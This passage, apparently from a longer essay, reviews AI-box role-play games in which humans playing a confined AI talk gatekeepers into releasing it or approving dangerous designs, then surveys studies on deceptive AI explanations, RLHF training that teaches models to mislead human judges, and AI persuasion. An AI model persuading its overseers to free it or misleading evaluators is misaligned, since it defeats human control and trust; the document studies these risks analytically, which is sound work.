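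Gatekeepers must keep talking for the agreed time, but they can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and can drop out of character to do so. They may not talk to friends during the game. They have the last word in any dispute about the rules, and they announce the release themselves. This was Yudkowsky's answer to Wiik's worry that a lying AI player could cheat.

Neither player may reveal what was said unless both agree. Yudkowsky argued that people who read a transcript would tell themselves they wouldn't have fallen for that argument. He also joked that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", though in 2008 he said he had used no clever trick and had done it the hard way.

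### The games on record

After the first two games, people offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play again. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

Tuxedage, a member of the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, lost as the AI in January 2013. In September, Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. To find out whether the win as the AI had been luck, Tuxedage then played the two highest bidders and lost to both. Tuxedage won twice more as the AI by the end of the year, for a record of three wins and three losses in that role.

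Since then, a few other players have written up their games. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) described winning as the AI and published most of the conversation. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) described giving in to a housemate called Ra. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, Double described forfeiting as the AI.

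| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | AI got out |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | AI got out after about four hours |
| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | Unnamed | Thousands of dollars | AI got out |
| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | Two unnamed players | Thousands of dollars | AI stayed in, twice |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Unnamed | Unknown | AI stayed in |
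| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None mentioned | AI stayed in |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 for an AI win | AI got out |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 if the AI won | AI stayed in |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Another high bidder | Unknown | AI stayed in |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | Unnamed (two games) | Unknown | AI got out, twice |
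| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None mentioned | AI got out after 2 hours 32 minutes |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | AI got out after about four hours |
| Undated | Double | DaemonicSigil | None | AI player forfeited |
| Undated | Anonymous | Anonymous | None mentioned | AI stayed in, but won large concessions |

The AI got out in eight of these sixteen games. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage played the AI in eleven of them, including six of the eight releases, so the results mostly reflect the play of two unusually determined people.

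### Who plays, and who reports it

A typical gatekeeper probably gives in much less than half the time. In September 2013, Tuxedage knew of only two people who had won as the AI, out of what Tuxedage called many, many games. Players have little reason to write up a game that ends as expected. One reader of Datawitch's report, who had won as gatekeeper, wondered whether people like themselves don't report it, and another mentioned an easy win against a friend in about 2015. Yudkowsky's protocol page also gives the impression that he never lost, because it still lists only his first two games.

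Releases can also go unreported, because giving in is embarrassing and the conversations can be personal. Datawitch said a lot in the chat that they would not want to see on a public forum. One reader of Tuxedage's report vaguely remembered someone else's earlier series of games, in which all but one of the gatekeepers had let the AI out. If that memory is accurate, the tally changes considerably.

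The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to confine a superhuman AI and could not imagine being persuaded to release it. They are the right people for testing whether someone with that view can be persuaded, but some gatekeepers played out of curiosity. SoundLogic, for example, couldn't imagine what arguments might work and wanted to find out. A curious gatekeeper has a reason to keep listening that a real guard might not have.

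Another reader of Tuxedage's report wondered whether people on LessWrong let the AI out because they are too good at taking arguments seriously. Nobody has tested this. If it is true, a committee of physicists and engineers would be at risk too, since people get onto such a committee partly because they will follow an argument to an unwelcome conclusion.

The rules have varied as well. Yudkowsky's protocol lets a gatekeeper answer every message with a single letter while browsing other websites. Tuxedage banned both, and pinkgothic played under Tuxedage's rules. A win against a gatekeeper who has to pay attention is more informative about persuasion, but it can't be pooled with games in which the gatekeeper could ignore most of the text.

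### Money and imaginary stakes

Yudkowsky won both games he played for $10 or $20 but only one of the three he played for thousands of dollars. The gatekeeper who released him in that game later said they had tried to be indifferent to the money and mainly wanted to see his methods. They doubted he could beat anyone with a real reason to win. Tuxedage's two losses to the highest bidders fit this view.

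Other explanations are possible. Yudkowsky thought the people who offered him large sums were curious, and not really convinced that a superhuman AI couldn't persuade them, so they differed from Russell and McFadzean in more than money. Five games are also too few to separate the effect of the stakes from luck. Some of Datawitch's readers offered a better test, in which they would play as gatekeeper and bet $10,000 of their own money against $1,000 from the AI player. An AI player with more than a one in eleven chance of winning would profit on average.

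Even $10,000 is tiny compared with the stakes inside the story. Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, asked in 2002 what the gatekeepers thought would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He suggested that other people question gatekeepers in public beforehand to show how committed they were. Yudkowsky liked the idea. But a gatekeeper who gives in still knows that there is no AI and that nothing will happen to the world.

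Datawitch conceded that the stakes in the game are lower, but replied that the gatekeeper's task is also easier. The gatekeeper has to hold out for a few hours rather than as a full-time job, and the opponent is not superintelligent. Real stakes could also make it harder to refuse, because a real AI might have a cure for cancer. Both the reason to refuse and the reason to agree would then be stronger, and we can't tell from the games which would grow more.

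### What the missing transcripts hide

Without a transcript, outsiders can't tell why a gatekeeper gave in. One of Datawitch's readers suggested that the AI player might have bribed the gatekeeper, or that the gatekeeper might have only pretended to be persuaded, having decided that publicity for the dangers of AI was worth a little embarrassment. As a compromise, another reader proposed that someone both players trust could read the conversation and report only whether such suspicions are true. A third person did something similar in SoundLogic's game, reading the logs and confirming that both players had followed the rules.

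pinkgothic went further and published the log, apart from a stretch that the players had to reconstruct from memory. Alexandra Surdina, who reviewed it as a neutral party, accepted it as a win but had one reservation. The players had agreed on a background story in which competent engineers had built the AI, and she thought this might have made the gatekeeper somewhat more trusting. She doubted that it had decided the result.

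Timing mattered more than the background story. The players had agreed that the AI would lose after two and a half hours, but the gatekeeper forgot to check the clock and released it two minutes after the deadline. Yudkowsky's protocol lets the AI continue while the gatekeeper is still listening, so the release was fair by that standard, but the gatekeeper would have won if he had set an alarm.

Before the game, this gatekeeper gave pinkgothic no chance of winning and gave a real confined AI a 25% chance against him. Afterwards he put the real AI's chance at 90%. He also raised his estimate of the chance that someone will create a general AI this century from 30% to 50%. The second increase is odd, because nothing a person says while pretending to be an AI is evidence about when real ones will arrive. Perhaps thinking about the subject for an evening had made it feel more real to him.

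Readers of the log responded much as Yudkowsky had predicted. One said they would never have done what the gatekeeper did, but the log convinced them that somebody would. Another still didn't believe the result.

### A human in the AI's place

A human playing the AI presumably argues less well than a superior intelligence would, so the games may understate the danger. Outside these games, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that real AI models were more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade.

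In other respects, a human player has advantages over a distant sender. Ra lived with Datawitch and knew them well. Tuxedage doubts that any easy, universal way of controlling people exists, and thinks that what works on one gatekeeper may not work on the next. If that is right, a sender who has to write twenty pages for strangers is much worse off than any of these AI players.

A letter also has to persuade people for longer. SoundLogic later decided that releasing the AI had been a mistake, but had been willing to release it for quite a while, which would have been long enough for a real AI to get out. But a power plant takes years to build, so the people building it would have time for second thoughts.

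### One release is enough to refute "I could always say no"

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide whether that is better than nothing. I think an anecdote can clearly be enough for his narrow purpose. Someone who says "Nothing anyone says could persuade me" is making a prediction about every possible conversation, and releasing the AI once refutes it. Datawitch, who had told Ra that losing was impossible, likewise argues that one win is enough to make the point, given how many handicaps the AI player has.

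McFadzean released the AI in July 2002, even though he could have attributed Russell's earlier release of it to a weakness that other people don't share. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people who fail to think of an argument that would convince them haven't shown that none exists.

But every gatekeeper was able to refuse for a while, and two held out to the end against Yudkowsky and three against Tuxedage, so even a skilled human can't reliably persuade a willing opponent to let the AI out. In *The AI Box Experiment*, Byzantine Laser's thread on the forum of a science-fiction role-playing game, a contributor called Arenamontanus also passed on a colleague's observation that real prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, yet very few get out that way. One difference is that no single jailer has the authority to release them, and a committee of gatekeepers would have the same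 protection.

### Why accepting a blueprint doesn't count

The games are a much better model of a prison than of a message that contains a design. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI wins only if the gatekeeper explicitly decides to release it. Accepting "a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device" doesn't count, even though a real AI could obviously use one to escape. For a committee that has drawings of a power plant, the danger lies entirely in accepting the design.

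The AI player also decides how every test turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here is one", and the players assume it works. The gatekeeper can't report that the cure killed the patients unless the AI player says so. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. The gatekeeper can't consult real friends but may ask the AI to respond to advice from imaginary ones.

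These rules suit Yudkowsky's question because they stop a gatekeeper from winning by inventing a failed test, and they simulate an AI clever enough to disguise its thoughts. But they also remove most of what would protect a committee from an alien sender. The sender could lie about what its device does, but it couldn't control the reading on a thermometer in Geneva. The committee would also have real time to deliberate and real colleagues to consult.

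The gatekeeper's task is simpler than the committee's in one way, because everyone knows before the game begins that the gatekeeper is supposed to refuse. The game tests only whether they will. The committee doesn't know the right answer, because the power plant might be exactly what the sender says it is. Players may agree to pretend that the AI came from an interstellar signal, but the gatekeeper's task stays the same.

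### The AI that lost and got its nanobots

In one undated game, an AI player spent two hours and twenty minutes trying to persuade an anonymous gatekeeper who behaved like a government office. The gatekeeper rejected some of the AI's proposed tests as illegal and delayed other suggestions to consult an imaginary colleague. The AI lost because the gatekeeper never released it. But by the end, the gatekeeper had given it access to the medical databases of the top 500 American hospitals and round-the-clock video from mobile phone users, and had allowed the release of nanobots into the atmosphere.

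The AI player had designed the nanobots, each of which was connected to GPS and received current information from the CDC, the American public health agency. According to the AI player, the gatekeeper's engineers had verified them. The gatekeeper did not trust the AI enough to release it, but let people use its design on the whole planet.

One reader of the account pointed out that the AI could have hidden a small flaw in the nanobots, such as a tendency to kill a bacterium that an ecosystem needs, and then offered to stop the damage in return for its freedom. Another replied that nobody had shown that such a flaw would be easy to get past engineers, who have good tools for analysing programs and blueprints. The game can't settle whether engineers would have caught the flaw, because there was no blueprint to analyse and their approval was just part of the story.

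The gatekeeper's generosity may not mean much either, because the nanobots were imaginary and giving them away doesn't lose the game. The gatekeeper found the game uninteresting and didn't write a summary, so only the AI player's account exists. Gatekeepers in another AI player's games were stricter, and none of them let out even unpowered pieces of the AI.

Still, the game illustrates how someone can hold firm on the question they prepared for and give way on another that matters just as much. This gatekeeper had prepared to refuse a release. A committee that has resolved never to run code from the message might feel just as safe when it approves the power plant.

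### The Trojan Horse variant

Yudkowsky noticed this gap in 2002. One of his ideas for future games was to let the AI also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a "Trojan Horse" gift, with a third person reading the conversation to judge whether this had happened. He said that such a game would need much more time than he had, and that anyone who wanted to try it would have to do so without him. None of the games in the table used this rule.

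Anders Sandberg, another member of the mailing list, came closest, with an ordinary role-playing game. The players in his gaming group had just accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation. He concluded that one should never accept "femtotech devices from superintelligences you don't know". Yudkowsky replied that a role-playing version probably should allow Trojan Horses, but asked him to label the results as role-playing. Players in such games want both sides to have a fair chance, whereas finding that the AI had no chance at all would be a perfectly good result for the AI-box experiment.

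Sandberg then sketched a stricter version in which the AI could only exchange information with people. It might offer them computer code and suggest that they run it, but it couldn't run the code itself or stop them from examining it for hidden dangers, "for years, if necessary". If the code were a power plant and the AI gave no replies, this would be very close to the committee's situation.

Arenamontanus similarly noted on the role-playing forum that "freeing" an AI could mean building something or following advice that seems innocuous. He wanted someone to run the experiment properly, with transcripts, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote. He thought this would be hard to arrange because many people who study AI ethics are already convinced and would rather work on other problems.

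A proper version would also need a real design whose effects the judge knows and the gatekeeper doesn't. Otherwise the judge could only report that the gatekeeper had accepted a gift, which is the right thing to do if the sender is honest.

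## Do people believe a false claim more readily when it comes with an explanation?

The players in the AI-box games made up the designs and their effects as they went along, so nobody could be wrong about a design. Researchers who study explanations use claims they already know to be true or false, so they can count how often false reasons mislead people. In several experiments, people believed a false claim somewhat more when it came with reasons. In others, the reasons made no difference or helped people notice the mistake. The outcome seems to depend mainly on whether readers can check the explanation against something its writer doesn't control.

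### False reasons for false headlines

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with 1,192 Americans. Each participant rated twenty statements, either all news headlines or all trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict on the statement and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Half of the participants saw only the verdict, while the others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a language model that newer systems have long since surpassed.

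One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2. The honest explanation was that the organisation had never mentioned such an event. The deceptive explanation was that the group was about to launch a national bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology", with stops in cities including Raleigh.

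A peer-reviewed version followed, in which Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, concentrated on the 589 people who had rated headlines. Their regression implies these average ratings:

| Headline | AI's verdict | Verdict alone | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | "False" (honest) | 1.68 | 1.61 |
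| False | "True" (deceptive) | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | "True" (honest) | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | "False" (deceptive) | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Deceptive reasons therefore moved ratings a further quarter of a point in the wrong direction, for both true and false headlines. Both versions of the paper give larger figures, 0.32 for false headlines and 0.72 for true ones, but those are interaction terms in the regression, which compare the effect of reasons after a deceptive verdict with their effect after an honest one. For false headlines, reasons raised belief by 0.25 after a deceptive verdict and lowered it by 0.07 after an honest one, a difference of 0.32.

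Most of the effect came from the bare verdict, which raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and cut belief in true ones by about a point. But the extra quarter-point from adding an explanation was enough to make people find false headlines more believable than true ones. After bare deceptive verdicts, they had still found the true ones slightly more believable. Even with deceptive explanations, the average rating of a false headline stayed below 3, the middle of the scale, so the typical reader still leaned towards disbelief.

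For trivia, by contrast, a deceptive verdict without reasons moved ratings by more than a point, and adding reasons made no significant further difference. Perhaps people who have no opinion on a trivia question take the AI's word for it. The preprint also mislabels at least one trivia item, listing "The black box in a plane is black" as true, although flight recorders are orange.

According to the preprint's title, deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones. Headline ratings moved by an average of 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. However, the researchers had not preregistered this comparison, meaning they had not committed to it before seeing the data. They suggest that novelty and emotion make deceptive explanations more gripping. Another possibility is that people already lean towards the right answer, so an honest explanation leaves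 them little to change.

Psychologists had found similar effects long before language models. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and others, in which people agreed to a request more often when it came with a reason, even a trivial one. They also cite research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand something complicated after a superficial explanation. The nanobot blueprints could easily give people the same illusion.

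### What protected readers, and what did not

Danry and colleagues gave participants three questions from a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people reject the first answer that comes to mind. They found no evidence that high scorers resisted deceptive explanations better than low scorers. People who trusted AI more were swayed more by deceptive verdicts, but adding explanations did not widen the gap between them and less trusting people.

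Self-rated knowledge did not help much either. The paper suggests that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations, perhaps from overconfidence, but its regression terms add up to a milder result. People one standard deviation higher in self-rated knowledge believed false headlines 0.16 points less after a deceptive verdict without an explanation, and 0.05 points less after a deceptive explanation. The explanation removed most of their advantage but did not reverse it. The study did not measure what participants actually knew, so these figures are weak evidence about real experts.

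For false headlines, people believed deceptive explanations about a quarter of a point less when the explanations were logically invalid. For true headlines, validity made no clear difference. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. The bus-tour explanation looks invalid by that standard, since Planned Parenthood could tour the whole country without announcing an Abort-a-Palooza. The preprint's text describes the effect on false headlines as an increase in belief, but the coefficient is negative, and the peer-reviewed version corrects the wording.

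This helps readers who face a clumsy writer, but a superior intelligence would presumably leave no gaps in its logic. It could start from a false premise, such as a false claim about how the device behaves when it overheats, and reason validly from there.

### Answers trained to win approval

GPT-3 had not been trained to deceive these readers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training rewards a model for seeming right. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. Developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly.

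In the main task, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could consult the story as they did so. In a second task, the model wrote computer programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one, which they could run and test with their own tests.

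RLHF barely improved the answers but made the wrong ones more convincing. Readers accepted 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after it. With a second reward model, built from general preferences about chatbot answers, the figure rose from 47% to 70%. The students accepted 30% of the faulty programs before training and 48% after it. They spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the increase. Many faulty programs passed every test they wrote. On the stories, the trained model made up better evidence and contradicted itself less.

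Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model did not receive the stories at all. When they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They still consider the underlying danger plausible.

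Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They said many companies still cut texts short and that real human judges don't have time to check long documents either.

The critics are probably right that well-run training would produce a smaller effect. But people did accept more wrong answers, and the flawed set-up resembles the committee's problem. A judge that could not look up the facts rewarded a model for sounding right, and the model learned to write arguments that people accepted. This happened without anyone intending to deceive, and a bait could likewise become persuasive through repeated copying without anyone designing it.

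### Experiments from 2026

The committee would be assessing a claim much harder to judge than a headline. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed each of 205 people forty questions from several fields and at several levels of difficulty, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and thirty were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

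People said they had relied on the explanation in about two-thirds of cases, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 versus 4.59). On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, but on hard questions people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine, but about a point less in mathematics and logic. One likely reason is that readers can find a mistake in a derivation just by checking the steps, but can't tell from the text alone whether a statement about a drug is false.

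Every wrong answer in this experiment came with an explanation, so the results can't show how much of the trust was due to the explanations. The researchers had also screened out the explanations that another AI model rated as least trustworthy.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include answers without explanations. They chose problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited people with a high school education, who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. According to the abstract, explanations raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but the evidence in the tables is weaker. A one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong answers only from about 54% to 57%. With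 25 people in each group, a three-point difference could easily be chance.

Another group saw arguments both for and against each answer. They accepted about 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, the lowest acceptance rate for wrong answers in the study. A hostile sender has no reason to argue against its own design, so the recipients would have to write the counterarguments themselves.

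*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a result closer to that of Danry and colleagues. People who saw only an AI's prediction already followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations led people to follow wrong predictions more often, by at least as much as for right ones, and did not meaningfully improve accuracy. People took longer to answer when the explanations were persuasive, but the extra time did not keep them from following wrong predictions more often.

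### When reasons make a mistake easier to see

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong answers because checking is often not worth the effort. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of a maze's four exits was real. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

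Highlighting the route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Solving such a maze from scratch is tedious, but following a coloured line until it hits a wall is fairly quick. The explanation helped less when the researchers wrote out the route as a list of directions, which takes more work to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

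In a simple version of this account, an answer has probability *q* of being wrong, accepting a wrong answer costs *L*, and checking takes effort worth *c* and finds an existing mistake with probability *d*. Checking is worthwhile when *qdL* > *c*. The highlighted route lowers *c* and probably raises *d*, while higher pay raises *L*.

Later studies have found similar benefits with text. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They corrected 27.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw only its answer, and 47.5% when they also saw an AI-written explanation. With the explanation, they also agreed more often with its right answers, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. This is the best result for explanations among these experiments, though people still failed to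 correct more than half of the mistakes. LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the question.

The evidence from fact-checking is more mixed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that earlier studies found smooth summaries could persuade people of wrong conclusions. In its own experiment, explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and set out how it bore on the verdict did not make people rely more on wrong advice than they would have with no explanation. The paper suggests that quoted evidence lets readers notice when something is out of context, and warns that stronger models may write more misleading explanations.

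### Why an unfamiliar design is different

The highlighted route exposed the AI's mistakes because participants could check it against the maze, which the AI could not change. The researchers also made the explanations accurate, so a wrong answer always came with a visibly wrong route. A hostile sender can give inaccurate explanations. If a device relies on physics that nobody on Earth knows, the sender supplies both the explanation and the physics needed to check it, so it can leave out facts that would show the explanation is false.

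The committee has a far stronger motive to check than anyone in a maze study, because *L* in the formula is enormous. But *L* is multiplied by *d*, the chance that checking finds the mistake. If the text is consistent and its one false premise concerns unknown physics, *d* is close to zero no matter how often the committee rereads the text. The committee would need a way to test the premise that doesn't depend on the text.

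People could check some parts of most rationales, such as arithmetic or familiar chemistry. Checking would expose a careless sender, but a careful one would get those parts right, which could do harm by leading people to trust the rest. The working transistor, for example, might lead them to trust the claim about Germany.

### From headlines to a power plant

Rating a headline is very different from deciding to build something. Moving someone from 2.39 to 2.64 on a five-point scale would not get a power plant built, since a sensible committee would want to be nearly certain that the device was safe. Participants also had to answer every question, whereas a committee that can't decide can leave the device unbuilt, which is the safe choice if the sender is hostile. The committee would also have months, while Wen's readers had three minutes.

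Other differences favour the sender. People already know something about politics and the news, which probably limited how far GPT-3 could change their beliefs. They would know nothing about undiscovered physics, and the results of Fan and colleagues suggest that false explanations are most persuasive when readers find the question hard. The explanations in these experiments were also short and came from models much less capable than a superior intelligence, or even than the AI systems of late 2026.

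There is little evidence about experts. In Fan's experiment, people with doctorates, not necessarily in the subject of the question, were more sceptical than most, but they still gave wrong answers an average trust of 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.87 for right ones. The student programmers in Wen and colleagues' study came closest to engineers reviewing a design. They knew the programming language and could run the program as often as they liked within ten minutes, yet they accepted nearly half of the faulty programs. Engineers with a year would think of many more tests. But the students could run a faulty program without harming anyone, and the committee may not be able to test the power plant as safely.

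## How persuasive is AI now, and how much further could persuasion go?

Most of the explanations in those experiments were a few sentences long, and readers couldn't reply to them. Other researchers have told AI systems to change people's minds in full conversations, and compared them with skilled humans. By 2026 the AI systems were more persuasive than the humans. Their effects were large for a conversation of about 15 minutes, but mostly faded within a year. People disagree about how much larger the effects could get.

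### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders, a set of four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. The researchers recruited 6,923 people online and matched each one, on arrival, with either a human or an AI system. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured every effect against that group.

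The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance:

| Human persuaders | Help and incentives | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £10 for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours' practice, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice, same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
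| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues, eight paid hours of research, same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, they made about 50% more claims, but their improvement of one point could be chance. The table's last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment. By the same measure, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching, so coaching narrowed the gap by about a third.

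The best individual human, a coached debater, moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

### Why the AI won

The AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. To test whether speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait as long as a debater would and keep its messages about as short. The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points. Their enjoyment and their sense that the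 AI understood them each fell about half as much.

Across the thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation between averages, and slowing the AI down changed its pace and length as well as the number of claims it made. But the explanation fits both results, and humans who made more claims were also more persuasive.

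Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The difference would matter a lot for a committee with a year to read. If members are mostly impressed by the number of claims, they may stop being impressed as they go through them one by one. But if each member is persuaded by the one argument that suits them, a year gives everyone time to find it.

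More claims bring diminishing returns. The normal version of the AI made three times as many claims as the slowed version and moved people 4.2 points more, or about 2.6 points for each doubling of claims. Twenty pages written as densely as the AI's messages would contain about 200 claims. If the same curve held that far, those pages would move an average reader by about 20 points, six more than conversation with the AI did.

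That estimate may be too high for a letter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three earlier experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The texts therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of the conversations. Some of the loss was probably due to the texts being so short, which a sender with twenty pages could avoid.

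The 2026 experiments suggest that readers are unlikely to notice false claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that a partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (*r* = 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

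In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When the AI was free to lie, it was about as good at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it. When the researchers told it to give only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting the theories. At first sight, then, truth seems to matter here, even though readers can't recognise it.

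The likely explanation is that few true facts support a false theory, so an AI limited to true facts runs out of arguments. A committee can't impose that limit on an alien sender. Costello and colleagues also found that a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments, but someone has to know the truth to write it.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

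Some changes of mind last longer than others. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Perhaps people who give up a false belief keep coming across facts that support the change, while people who switch sides on a tax policy keep hearing arguments from the other side. If so, belief in an alien device might also last, because nobody on Earth would have independent facts that count against it.

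The fading of persuasive effects would help if a government had to approve the power plant again at every stage of construction. But participants had only their memory of one conversation, while committee members could reread the twenty pages whenever they began to doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation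 moved it by 0.36, over ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The 21-point figure is not comparable with the roughly 13 points in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, because it counts people who changed sides, while theirs is an average movement along a scale. The covert arguments may also have had little effect because people rarely brought up economic policy.

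Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force people to sit through an open attempt to persuade them. Their reasoning is convincing when applied to voters, most of whom would rather talk about something else, but it doesn't apply to a committee whose job is to read an argument to the end.

### From opinions to decisions

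A committee does harm by acting on its opinion, so it matters whether AI can change people's choices as well as their opinions. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to an AI and others to canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

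Linch thinks the researchers overstate this result, because decisions about a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. Larger decisions may also depend on different things. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI conversations could change political behaviour as well as attitudes. But the approaches that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that got people to act, and conversations with a lot of information were less effective at prompting action.

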